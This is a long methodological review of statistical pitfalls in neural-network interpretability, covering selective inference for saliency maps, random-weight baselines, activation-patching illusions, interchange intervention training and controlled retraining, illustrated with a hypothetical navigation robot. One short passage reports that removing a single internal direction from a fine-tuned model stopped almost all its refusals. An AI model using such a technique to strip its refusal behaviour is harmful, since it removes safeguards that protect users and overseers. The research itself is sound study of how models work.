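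Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi (2023), in *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region*, computed selective p-values for saliency maps, comparing the highlighted region with the same region in a healthy person's scan. On an image with no tumour, the ordinary p-value was 0.00 and the selective one was 0.43. Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Test for Attention Map in Vision Transformer*, extended the approach to attention maps, using a grid search to find $\mathcal{Z}$. On their tumour-free image, the ordinary p-value was 0.000 and the selective one was 0.801. In both papers, the selective p-value for an image with a real tumour was still zero to the precision reported. The review *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) also cites a version for saliency maps of graph neural networks.

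Kriegeskorte and colleagues called this option modelling the selection, and no methods for it existed in 2009. It requires assumptions about the noise, which both papers take to be Gaussian with a variance that is known or estimated from separate data. Both also test hypotheses about pixel brightness, so a small p-value is evidence that the highlighted region differs in brightness from its comparison, not that the network represents tumours. Most probing studies can easily get new examples, so they are better off splitting their data.

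### Naming a feature from its strongest examples

Researchers often name a neuron or feature by reading the few texts that activate it most. This is also selection, because those texts are the extremes of a very large sample and may be very different from the rest.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave an early demonstration in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. For each of several neurons in BERT's last layer, they looked at the ten sentences that activated it most. Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 seemed to respond to those about the meaning of songs. Its top sentences from Wikipedia were about historical events and began with dates, while those from novels described people taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

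The researchers then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were random. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, but in only 14% of the random sets. But they also found one in 82% of the sets chosen using a random direction through the activations. Across the four collections of text, each neuron had about 2.5 different patterns on average.

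The patterns in the sentences were real. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute them partly to BERT giving similar sentences similar activations, so that the most extreme sentences in almost any direction lie close together and share a topic. The topic changes between collections because each collection occupies its own part of the activation space. Testing on more Quora questions would therefore tend to confirm the theory about songs. A feature's name needs to be tested on other kinds of text, and on examples from the middle of the feature's range as well as the top.

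Both kinds of selection can occur in one study. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) selected the most predictive features for each dataset from the roughly 131,000 in a sparse autoencoder, then had a language model describe what each selected feature responds to. Some descriptions fitted the dataset. For example, one of the top features for a dataset about whether historical figures were male responded to references to women. Other descriptions were wrong, and some of the selected features seemed unrelated to their dataset's subject.

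### Convincing results from untrained networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) is named after the fish in the brain scanner. Its opening demonstration uses a BERT with random weights and 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews. The researchers averaged the activations over each sentence and, at every layer, correlated the main directions of variation with whether the review was positive. They deliberately did not correct for multiple tests, and some of the correlations were significant at the 0.05 level. A simple probe on the same activations also did better than chance in cross-validation.

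These two results have different causes. The correlations come from the same error as in the salmon study, and according to the paper, a standard correction should remove them. The probe's success probably reflects real information. Even a network with random weights gives "awful" and "wonderful" different activations, so averaging the activations over a sentence retains some information about which words it contains. Sentiment can therefore be decoded from this network, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network had learned it.

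The paper's appendix proposes a test for that conclusion. Researchers run the same analysis on the trained network and on $B$ copies with random weights, and calculate

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{random networks that score at least as high}\}}{B+1}$$

With 20 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the result is significant at the 0.05 level only if the trained network outperforms all 20.

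The researchers tried this on probes for three concepts:

- **Sentiment.** On 1,000 film-review sentences, every layer of trained BERT did far better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. The later layers did show an upward trend.
- **Parts of speech.** Only the middle layers beat the random copies, and by a much smaller margin than they beat the baseline of always choosing the commonest tag.
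- **Locations of places.** Here the random copies of a small Pythia language model kept its trained word embeddings. The embeddings alone already predicted latitude and longitude better than guessing, and only the final layers of the trained model clearly improved on random layers.

The sentiment result doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. Averaging over words favors a network that only passes word identity along, and 20 random copies are too few for a sensitive test. Testing each of BERT's 12 layers separately also reintroduces the problem of choosing among layers. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, would require a p-value below 0.0042 and therefore at least 239 random copies. Comparing the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each random copy takes less compute, and it accounts for the choice of layer because every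 network's best layer is picked the same way.

Other methods have also performed as well with random weights as with trained ones. Jeon and colleagues found that untrained versions of half of their EEG models matched or beat the pretrained versions on sleep and emotion tasks. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each sampled feature, then used that description to judge which highlighted words activated the feature. A feature counted as more interpretable the more often the language model was right.

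The scores from trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model and were further apart for the smaller ones. In a control, a trained model received fresh random noise in place of each word's embedding, and the scores fell to near chance, so the scoring method can give low scores when there is nothing consistent to describe.

Heap and colleagues suggest that the sparse structure may already be in the text. A given word occurs rarely, and a random network may preserve or sharpen that pattern. Consistent with this, the random networks' features tended to respond to one word or a few, while the trained networks' features became less tied to particular words in later layers. The researchers claim only that a high average score can't establish that the features came from training, not that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

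Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.69 against 0.72 for predicting concepts from single features. One restriction still left plenty of room for learning, because it let each feature's direction move until its cosine similarity with its random starting point fell to 0.8. Their experiment on artificial data is harder to dismiss. It had 3,200 known features, and in its more realistic version three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of them while explaining about 71% of the variance.

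### Why supervised concepts pass the random-weights test

A random-weights baseline tests whether training made a difference. For a supervised concept, training nearly always does, because it included the concept's labels. If the navigation robot's probe scores 97% on the trained network and 70% on every random copy, the network passes easily, but the researcher still can't tell whether steering or $L_{\text{near}}$ made nearness readable.

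In Fatan Serj and colleagues' vision network, for example, probes scored about 20 points higher after training than before it, whether or not label gradients had shaped the features. The untrained baseline alone therefore can't show whether they had. Adding more random copies would lower the p-value without resolving this.

Even two meaningless groups of images would pass if the network had learned to sort new images into them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recognises that different baselines suit different questions, and lists partially trained checkpoints and shuffled labels among the alternatives. For the robot, the relevant comparison is with a network trained the same way except for the near/far labels.

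### Several explanations that fit equally well

According to the paper, non-identifiability is a harder problem than false positives from random networks. Non-identifiability means that the evidence fits several incompatible explanations equally well. If a researcher reports one of them, fresh data of the same kind can't correct that choice, because the other explanations would fit that data too.

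Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed how common this can be in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units each, to compute XOR (exactly one of two inputs is true). The network was small enough to check every possible circuit, meaning any part of the network that might compute XOR by itself. They found 85 that did so perfectly. They also tested two algorithms that the network might be using, and found 159 perfect ways to match them to its activations.

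*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a smaller example of how this happens. Two units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. If a researcher switches off B, the network still works, so A seems to be the whole explanation. Switching off A instead makes B seem to be the whole explanation. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help to choose between them, since they are equally simple.

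A different experiment does settle it. Setting A to 1 while the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which couldn't happen if B alone produced the output. Setting B to 1 rules out A alone in the same way, leaving only the explanation that includes both units. The researchers could choose the right intervention because they had built the network. They note that finding such an intervention is still an open problem in large networks, where backup routes may operate only in some contexts.

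## What interventions on a supervised concept can show

In the two-unit example, changing a unit's value settled a question that no amount of observation could. Similarly, a researcher can change nearness in the robot's activations and watch what the robot does, which can show whether the network uses the concept. This does not necessarily avoid circularity from the objective, because training can guarantee the result of an intervention too. A flexible enough search can also find an intervention that works in almost any network.

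### Steering, ablation and interchange

Suppose the robot is in a corridor six metres from its dock, and the researcher also has an image taken half a metre from the dock. Let $h_b$ be a layer's activations for the corridor image (the base) and $h_s$ its activations for the dock image (the source). Let $v$ be the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and suppose that $v \cdot h$ is −2 for the corridor and 3 for the dock. The researcher can change the corridor run in three ways:

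- *Steering* adds a chosen multiple of the direction, $h_b + \alpha v$. With $\alpha = 5$, the value rises from −2 to 3.
- *Ablation* removes whatever lies along the direction, so the value becomes 0.
- An *interchange intervention*, also known as activation patching, copies the value from the source run into the base run:

$$h_b' = h_b + (v\cdot h_s - v\cdot h_b)\,v$$

The rest of $h_b'$ still comes from the corridor, and the later layers run as usual. If the robot now slows down in the middle of the corridor, those layers respond to the value along $v$.

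Steering with $\alpha = 20$ would give a value of 18, which may be far above any value a real image produces. Even zero can be abnormal if real values run from 4 to 9. An interchange uses a value that a real image did produce, though there might be no image that produces it together with the rest of the corridor's activations.

*COMPASS* (2026), a paper on steering language models, points out that researchers can compute a steering direction at any attention head (a part of a transformer that moves information between words) by subtracting one group's average activations from another's. The direction exists even if the head doesn't affect the output, so having one is no evidence that steering along it will do anything. Choosing heads by how well the concept can be decoded from their activations can therefore select some where steering has no effect, or the opposite of the intended effect.

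### Effects that follow from the algebra

Now suppose that the researcher measures the auxiliary head's output instead of the robot's speed. The head computes $w \cdot h + b$, and $v$ is $w$ scaled to length 1. Steering changes this score by $\alpha\lVert w\rVert$. Ablation reduces it to $b$ for every image. After an interchange, the score is

$$w\cdot h_b' + b = w\cdot h_s + b$$

which is exactly the score for the source image. The head will report that the dock is near every time, and this is no discovery. The same algebra holds for a random $w$ in an untrained network.

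Training guarantees less about the internals of a fine-tuned assistant. Du and colleagues found that removing one direction from a tuned model stopped almost all of its refusals. Developers had trained the model to refuse, so something inside it had to control refusal, but it is surprising that removing a single direction was enough.

The robot's speed is a more informative outcome because the near/far labels didn't specify how fast the robot should go. If copying nearness into the corridor run slows the robot down, its steering layers use the representation. This doesn't show that the concept is emergent, because $L_{\text{near}}$ may have created the representation, and the steering layers may then have learned to use it because it was available.

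A claim that a model uses a concept also has to specify which output the concept affects. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) describes features that reliably indicated physical concepts but had no effect on the output head that estimates a neutrino's direction. The paper calls causality "head-relative" because a feature that doesn't affect one output may still affect another.

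### Concepts that the network represents but does not use

An auxiliary head can be a side branch. If the steering layers multiply $h$ by a matrix $S$ and $Sw = 0$, moving the activations along $w$ changes the head's output but leaves the steering command unchanged. Nearness is then perfectly decodable, but the steering layers don't use it along that direction.

Many robotics researchers now attach heads to their models only during training. *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) adds linear heads to a planning model so that its internal state includes the quantities that define success, then removes them before use. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) goes further by making linear readability itself the training target, and also discards the heads afterwards. A probe that recovers the target from such a model mostly confirms that the loss worked. Researchers have to measure separately whether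 the robot follows instructions better.

A supervised concept can have no effect on behavior even when the network has a connection built to use it. In *Wiring Matters* (2026), a head predicts affordances, the actions that objects allow, and a bridge feeds its output back into a robot's controller. A stop-gradient keeps the affordance loss from changing the rest of the network, because in early experiments that loss had ruined instruction following. The bridge's weights start at zero, and they never grew when the controller could already solve its task from existing features. In those cases, the injected information had no effect when the robot ran.

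Besides their 2020 experiments on grammatical tense, Ravichander and colleagues built an artificial task in which a network had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. They then inserted a *c* at a random later position in half the strings. The *c* had no bearing on the answer, but a probe could detect it well above chance. Smaller encoders did the main task equally well but retained less about the *c*. The researchers inferred from the task's design that the network didn't need this information, but they did not remove it from the activations to check whether the answers changed.

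*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) looks for unused information behind the mistakes of two vision-language models, which answer questions about images. If such a model calls a red traffic light green, either its activations never represented the red or the model failed to use it. The team translated the activations for the object's part of the image into ranked lists of words at every layer. They trained one probe on how highly the right word ranked against its alternatives, and another to check that the activations identified the object. Both probes found the evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

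The probes are imperfect, so the researchers also derived a lower bound. Let $M = 1$ when the probes find the evidence and $M = 0$ when they don't. If we knew how often they find nothing when there is nothing to find, we could divide the observed rate of $M = 0$ by it to limit the share of errors without evidence. The researchers substituted the rate for the same images with noise added to the object:

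$$P(\text{encoded}\mid\text{error}) \ge 1 - \frac{P(M = 0\mid\text{error})}{P(M_{\text{noisy}} = 0\mid\text{error})}$$

This gives at least 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. The bound assumes that the probes detect nothing at least as often when the evidence is really missing as when the object is noisy. That could be false if the probes partly respond to the object's identity, for instance by detecting "yellow" whenever the activations indicate a banana, because noise that hides the banana would also prevent that detection.

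Veikherman and colleagues then increased the models' attention to the object. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probes had found evidence and 12% of the others. The difference supports their diagnosis, though most errors of both kinds remained. Calling the evidence "unused" is also a little strong, since it may have made "red" more likely without making it the top answer. One would have to remove the evidence to find out.

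### Training for the causal test

Geiger and colleagues developed a method, interchange intervention training, that puts the causal test into the loss. The developer writes a small program for the task and assigns each of its intermediate variables to a group of units. Training repeatedly picks a base input $b$ and a source input $s$, copies the variable $V$ from source to base in the program $C$, and copies the matching units $H$ in the network $N$. The loss penalises any difference between the two outputs:

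$$L_{\text{IIT}} = \sum_{b,s}\ell\big(N_{H\leftarrow H(s)}(b),\; C_{V\leftarrow V(s)}(b)\big)$$

Their smallest example computes AND. The program stores each input in its own variable and answers "true" if both are 1. The network has two units,

$$h_1 = 0.45x_1 + 0.05x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.05x_1 + 0.5x_2$$

and answers "true" if their sum exceeds 1. It is right on all four inputs. Now take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, and copy the first variable across. The program has a 1 from each input and answers "true", but the network's sum is 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so it answers "false". Network and program disagree on 6 of the 32 possible swaps. After one training update they agree on all of them.

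If the loss reaches zero, every such swap has the same effect in the network as in the program. The program is then a *causal abstraction* of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes this relation as a common language for this kind of interpretability research. A researcher who later runs the swaps and reports that the network implements the program has only confirmed that the training worked. Because of the head-as-probe guarantee, the same is true of a researcher who reports that the concept is decodable.

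The method also provides a direct comparison with auxiliary losses. In one task, an image contains four handwritten digits, and the top-left digit determines which of the other three the network must name. The training set left out certain digits in certain positions. On test images the results were:

| Training | Correct answers | Swaps that matched the program |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0% | 20.60% |
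| With linear auxiliary heads for the digits | 0% | 20.50% |
| Interchange intervention training | 93.93% | 94.85% |

Training linear heads to read the digits from labels did nothing to make the network use the digits as the program does. But auxiliary heads sometimes help. On a navigation task with written commands, they raised the share of matching swaps from 44.26% to 68.42% for new combinations involving colour, but left it at zero for new directions.

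The 94.85% does show that the trained structure extends to new combinations, which the loss alone did not guarantee. The standard network's score on its training images is more interesting for discovery, because that network matched the program on 88.80% of swaps even though no loss trained it to do so. Geiger and colleagues think this happens because convolutions keep information about each part of an image in its place.

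### Patches that open a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a patch can change behaviour as expected without finding anything the network normally uses. Their toy network copies its input $x$ to its output through three units:

$$h = (x,\,0,\,x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3$$

The third unit carries the input to the output. The first varies with the input but is disconnected from the output, and the second could affect the output but is dormant (always zero). Patching from an input of 5 into a run on 1, along the direction halfway between the first two units, changes the activations to (3, 2, 1) and the output to 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch has used variation in the disconnected unit to switch on the dormant one, which makes it appear to have found where the network stores $x$.

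They found the same pattern in the language model GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before naming the person John gives something to. The right answer is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. An algorithm searched for a direction that carries the order of the names, first in a feed-forward block that earlier work had found unimportant for this task, then in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds. The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the right name's lead over the wrong name in the model's scores. Above 100%, the wrong name scored higher on average.

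| What they patched | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations there | −8% | 123.6% |

The feed-forward direction depends heavily on its disconnected part, and patching the whole block has no useful effect. These results come from sentences with new names and wording, so testing on new sentences did not expose the problem.

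Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". They calculated that even the toy network's third unit fails the test. Without its disconnected part, that unit's direction shrinks to (0, 0.4, 0.2), and the patch from 5 into 1 gives only 1.8, compared with 2.6 for the supposedly illusory direction. If we rescale both shortened directions to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do, both give 5, because a network with a single output responds to only one direction. So the test can't identify the faithful direction in the toy network. It is more meaningful in GPT-2, where the block has 768 outputs.

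Wu and colleagues also noted that the 46.7% patch changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they read as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a component matters if it removes half the preference, because several components often share a signal. They accepted that the block might contain two real signals that normally cancel, but doubted that this happens in every block where such directions exist. Their doubt seems reasonable, particularly as they found an even stronger direction after replacing the block's weights with random ones.

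An auxiliary loss supplies one of the two directions that produce this effect. In the side-branch robot, $w$ varies strongly with nearness, but the steering layers don't use it. If we combine $w$ with any dormant direction that would slow the robot, patching along the mixture makes the robot appear to use nearness. A search that optimises for slowing the robot could find that mixture.

### Maps that fit untrained networks

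A search can also look for more complicated structures than directions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, considered reversible maps that recode a layer's activations, swap some of the recoded values and convert the result back. They proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it, under four further assumptions:

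- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- Some setting of each layer's activations produces each possible output.
- The algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers.

The proof establishes only that a map exists, so the researchers also tried to learn one. They used Pythia language models with random weights, which can't do the task with two names. A non-linear map still made the swaps match the algorithm 100% of the time. With linear maps, the 410-million-parameter model came close to a perfect match only once fully trained. The map can evidently compute what the network doesn't, much as a large probe can memorise labels.

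The non-linear maps passed tests on new sentences but failed when those sentences used names absent from training. Sutter and colleagues suggest restricting the map to linear functions if there is reason to think the features are linear. Training a concept through a linear head gives such a reason. But their linear maps sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the network solved the task, so even the linear maps may have learned part of the task themselves.

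### Conditions for a useful intervention

An intervention supports the claim that a network uses a concept when it affects a behaviour that neither the concept's labels nor an interchange loss specified. The researcher should fix the direction before looking at that behaviour. If the direction or map comes from a search, it must also work on inputs with new content, and the same search should fail on untrained copies of the network. Makelov and colleagues recommend patching at a bottleneck such as the residual stream, which makes the intervention less likely to act through a dormant pathway.

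An intervention also needs a control for the size of the change it makes. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) examines language models that mention several candidate answers while reasoning in writing. Replacing the activations before one mention with those from before a mention of a different candidate often changed which candidate came next. When the replacement came from another mention of the same candidate, the next candidate stayed the same 98.2% of the time. An equally large arbitrary change also had almost no effect, so the result depended on the candidate's identity rather than the size of the change.

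The model's final answer changed in 0.5% of the swapped cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap. The researchers had not decided in advance how small an effect would count as none, so they did not conclude that the final answer is insensitive to these activations.

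## Study designs that separate discovery from supervision

Interventions can establish that a network uses a concept. To find out where the concept came from, a researcher has to know what training included, and ideally compare networks whose training differed in only one respect. The work goes best in this order:

1. List every label, loss term, reward and tuning set that bears on the concept or on something correlated with it.
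2. State which claim the study tests.
3. Choose a comparison that isolates the label.
4. Keep separate data for selecting, fitting and testing.
5. Fix the analysis in advance.
6. Mark any result that remains circular.

Some of these steps are already standard. Machine-learning researchers routinely hold out test data, and in 2021 Ivanova and colleagues urged probing researchers to state their goals. Retraining on altered data is an established method in research on how language models learn grammar, but it is less established in probing. Three steps come from neuroimaging: using separate data to choose a layer or feature, registering an analysis plan (also a practice in psychology), and marking circular results, which comes from the fMRI policy of 2009. The supervision list comes from neither machine learning nor neuroimaging.

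### Listing the supervision

Suppose the navigation team kept full records. Its list for goal proximity might look like this:

| Source of supervision | How it bears on nearness |
|---|---|
| Near/far labels in $L_{\text{near}}$ | They are the concept's own labels |
| Example steering commands | They slow the robot down near the dock |
| Reward for docking | The robot can earn it only at the dock |
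| Pretrained image encoder | Its earlier labels included "charging station" |
| Choice of checkpoint | The team kept the saved version that predicted nearness best |

The last row is easy to miss because choosing a checkpoint doesn't change any weights. But if the team saved twenty versions of the network and released the one with the lowest $L_{\text{near}}$, the labels influenced which network the researcher is probing.

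The list should include labels for related quantities, even when their effect is hard to predict. In *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments*, no loss trained the agents to predict their position, but the loop-closure labels came from records of position. In one maze, a probe decoded position with 94.5–95.4% accuracy from agents with auxiliary losses and 88.6% from a simpler agent. In another maze, accuracy was 61.0–68.5% for the agents with auxiliary losses and 87.8% for the simpler agent, although the agents with auxiliary losses did better at the task. Those agents also had an extra recurrent layer and more inputs, so the auxiliary losses may not explain either difference.

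Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, offer a formal test that helps decide what counts as a stand-in for a label. They split a network into $f_1$, which turns an input into activations $z$, and $f_2$, which turns the activations into an output. A simple map $g$, such as a linear probe, reads the concept from the activations. They call the representation learned only if no equally simple map gets the same answer from the raw input. For example, a linear probe can recover rough world geography from counts of which words occur together, so recovering it from a language model's activations doesn't establish that the model learned it.

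They call a representation emergent only if no simple map $h$ can read it from the output, which means that no such $h$ satisfies

$$h(f_2(z)) = g(z)$$

A sentiment classifier fails this condition for sentiment because its output is the sentiment. The released robot could pass it for nearness because its only output is a steering command. During training, however, the network also had an auxiliary head whose output directly revealed nearness. The test therefore has to cover every output that training scored, including those from heads the developers later deleted. Researchers can find the deleted heads only in the training records.

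Outside researchers studying a commercial model will have to write "unknown" in several rows. They can still make claims about what a probe can decode or what the model uses, but a claim of emergence requires a complete list of training labels, because one missing label could overturn it.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

How much of the remaining work is necessary depends on the claim. Ivanova and colleagues similarly argue that any probe can test whether activations predict a feature at all, but only some can test whether later layers could easily use it.

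Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, an assessment of probing as a method, rates a claim as at most "proposed" if its only evidence is a successful probe. Adding an intervention can raise the rating to "causally suggestive", and adding control tasks and agreement between methods can raise it to "mechanistically supported". None of the criteria concerns the labels used to train the network, so a supervised concept could earn the top rating without any evidence about its origin.

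| Claim | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| The concept is decodable | A score on new data that played no part in any choice, compared with a control for what the probe learns by itself |
| Training made the concept easier to read | Lower scores from several random-weight copies under the same analysis |
| A particular label made it easier to read | Networks trained with and without the label, alike in other respects, with several seeds each |
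| The concept is emergent in this network | A complete supervision list with no labels or close stand-ins, and a score above the random-weight copies |
| The concept predates fine-tuning | A probe fitted and tested on the model from before fine-tuning |
| Networks of this kind learn the concept | The evidence for emergence, repeated over several seeds and preferably several architectures |
| The network uses the concept | An intervention that changes a behaviour the labels did not specify, and an equally large control change that doesn't |
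| A monitor will catch the behaviour | Detection and false-alarm rates on realistic cases from new sources |

### Retraining without the label

The most direct comparison is to retrain the network without the label and change nothing else. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues came close to running the robot experiment in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025). They trained simulated agents to find food and water and avoid predators on a 96-by-96 grid. They also trained an auxiliary head to predict each agent's position relative to its starting point. Linear decoders could then read an agent's position from its recurrent state, including its past and future positions up to 50–100 steps away.

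When the researchers trained agents without the auxiliary loss, position decoding no longer beat chance. The position code evidently depended on position labels, although the paper presents it as a sign of memory and planning that emerge without an explicit world model. The case for emergent behaviour is stronger, because removing the loss had little effect on how the agents moved around.

One objection to this design is that removing a label may alter other abilities. In the same experiment, agents trained without the auxiliary loss performed worse in large arenas, though not in small ones. If a network navigates badly, its activations may lack position information because it never learned the task properly. Simmons-Edler and colleagues think instead that poor position information caused the poor performance. Comparing decoding in small arenas, where both groups of agents did equally well,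 could separate these explanations. The target sweep in the grid-cell dispute dealt with the problem by counting only networks that met a fixed standard of performance.

The robot's team could also replace $L_{\text{near}}$ instead of deleting it, using a loss of the same weight for a placebo label, such as whether the ceiling lights are on. Both networks then have an extra task, but only one learns about the dock from it. This controls for any general benefit of an additional loss, but it can't help if learning about nearness itself improves the robot's navigation.

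### Withholding one concept from a family

When a network trains on many related labels, removing all of them can change it too much. Suppose a robot's network has ten auxiliary heads, each for a different landmark, such as the dock, the stairs or the lift. The team can train ten networks, each with a different head removed, and probe each network for the landmark it wasn't trained to label. Averaging the ten results makes the finding less dependent on the choice of landmark. This design would also suit the ten clinical concepts that Koh and colleagues labelled in knee X-rays.

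A good score on the withheld landmark is only limited evidence that the network learned the concept without supervision. Training on the other nine landmarks may be enough for the network to learn a general map of distances, from which it can infer the tenth. A probe could then read the withheld concept even though training never used its labels, but the result would still depend much on the labels for the other nine.

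Researchers who study grammar in language models use a similar method with text, known as "controlled rearing" or "filtered corpus training". *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment*, a 2026 paper on how models avoid ungrammatical overgeneralisations, describes it as an important paradigm. *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (2024) lists earlier uses, including work on subject–verb agreement and the English passive.

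*Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers remove every sentence whose subject contains a prepositional phrase, such as "the keys to the cabinet", from a model's training data, then test whether the model still makes the verb agree with "keys". A model that succeeds has never seen such a subject in training, but it could have worked out the answer from other sentences by learning that verbs agree with the main noun of their subject and that "keys" is the main noun of a phrase like "the keys to the cabinet" when the phrase is an object.

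Linguists call the removed sentences direct evidence and the remaining clues indirect evidence. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) varied the availability of direct evidence for several grammatical rules that children learn from very few examples. By their count, only 0.22% of the data was direct evidence for one way of forming questions, and only 0.067% was direct evidence for a rule about words like "herself". Removing so little can leave the training almost unchanged. To withhold fear or dishonesty from a language model, a researcher would have to delete far more.

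### What the robot's numbers would support

Suppose the team runs the comparison for nearness. These results are invented, and exactly half of the test images are near:

| Network and probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained with $L_{\text{near}}$ | 96% |
| Trained on steering alone | 71% |
| Random weights | 64% |
| Trained with $L_{\text{near}}$, probe fitted to shuffled labels | 50% |

The 50% score is a check on the procedure and doesn't show where the concept came from. Shuffled labels have no real relation to the images, so if a probe fitted to them scored 58% on new images, the team would have to look for a mistake, such as the same images appearing in both the training and test sets.

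With random weights, the probe scores 14 points above that. Those points come from the camera image, perhaps through the orange of the dock, so they can't be credited to training.

The evidence for emergence is the 7-point gain from random weights to training on steering alone. Learning to steer made nearness somewhat easier to read, even without near/far labels. Before calling this emergent, the team should apply the output test, which checks how well the speed command alone predicts nearness. If it does so 70% of the time because the example commands slow the robot near the dock, the steering targets are close to being near/far labels, and 71% is unremarkable.

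Adding $L_{\text{near}}$ raised accuracy by another 25 points, which is evidence that the auxiliary loss made nearness much more readable in this network. A researcher without the steering-only network would see only the rise from 64% to 96% and could easily attribute all 32 points to learning to navigate.

In *Emergent Semantic Representations in World Models through Physical Interaction without Linguistic Supervision*, Fang (2026) reports that a network trained through random exploration to model its surroundings gave 64.7% accuracy for direction, compared with 54.7% for an untrained encoder. The ten-point gap is good evidence that training mattered. Fang concludes that the geometry of the physical world organises the representation, but the gap alone can't establish this. Training similar networks in worlds with different geometries would be a better test.

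It is tempting to turn the robot's gaps into shares and report that the auxiliary loss accounts for 25 of the 46 points above chance, or 54%. But the shares depend on the scale. Log-odds, $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$ for an accuracy $a$, give more weight to improvements near 100%. Another option is to count bits. If the probe's errors are equally common on near and far images, its answers carry $1 - H_2(a)$ bits about nearness, where $H_2$ is the entropy of a yes/no event. The same four results then divide up like this:

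| Part of the rise from 50% to 96% | Accuracy | Log-odds | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 30% | 18% | 8% |
| Learning to steer | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| Adding $L_{\text{near}}$ | 54% | 72% | 83% |

The measured contribution of each loss also depends on the order in which the losses are added. Suppose the team trains one more network on $L_{\text{near}}$ alone, and its probe scores 94%. Steering adds 7 points to an untrained network but only 2 to one trained with the near/far labels. The auxiliary loss adds 30 points without steering and 25 with it. Neither figure for either loss is its true contribution, because the two kinds of training partly supply the same thing. The team should report only how the score changed when it added a particular loss to a particular setup.

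So far the team has trained one network of each kind. The 7-point gap in accuracy is probably not due to the choice of test images, because with 2,000 images each accuracy has a standard error of about one point or less. But two networks trained in exactly the same way from different random starting weights will also differ in accuracy, and the team can't measure that variation by testing on more images.

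Suppose the team trains five networks of each kind and the averages stay the same. If accuracies within each group have a standard deviation of $s$, a 95% confidence interval for the difference between two groups extends

$$2.31 \times s\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{5}+\tfrac{1}{5}}$$

on either side, where 2.31 comes from the $t$ distribution for groups of this size. With $s$ at 2 points, the gap for steering runs from about 4 to 10, and the evidence for emergence holds up. With $s$ at 6 points it runs from about −2 to 16, so the networks may have learned nothing about nearness from steering. The 25-point effect of the auxiliary loss would survive even then, with an interval from about 16 to 34.

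Such replication is practical for small networks. Simmons-Edler and colleagues used five seeds, and each run took a day or two on one GPU. At that rate, training five agents with the label and five without would take 10 to 20 GPU-days.

### Natural text supervises by degrees

A team training a robot can remove supervision of a concept by deleting a loss term. This is harder with a language model, because its training text mentions nearly every concept a researcher might want to probe, often in words that are close to labels. The objection that no concept in a language model is really unsupervised therefore has some merit, and a good response is to measure how much relevant text the model was trained on.

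Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied 25 factual relations, such as country to capital. They tested whether a single linear map could approximate the model's computation from subject to answer, and whether using that map to edit the subject's activations made the model give a different subject's answer. They also counted how often each subject and answer appeared together in the training data. The more often the pairs appeared together, the better the edits worked, with a correlation of 0.82.

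Good linear representations consistently appeared once the average count for a relation passed about 1,000 in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B, whether the model reached that count early or late in training. These results are observational, and facts that people mention often may differ from obscure ones in ways other than frequency.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained versions of OLMo-1B on different proportions of toxic text. As the proportion rose, the model's linear representation of toxicity became less entangled with other features. The models also wrote more toxic text, but methods for suppressing it at run time worked better and did less damage to general abilities. Removing all the text about a concept can therefore leave its representation more entangled and make it harder to suppress, and varying the amount of text is more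 informative than only comparing some with none.

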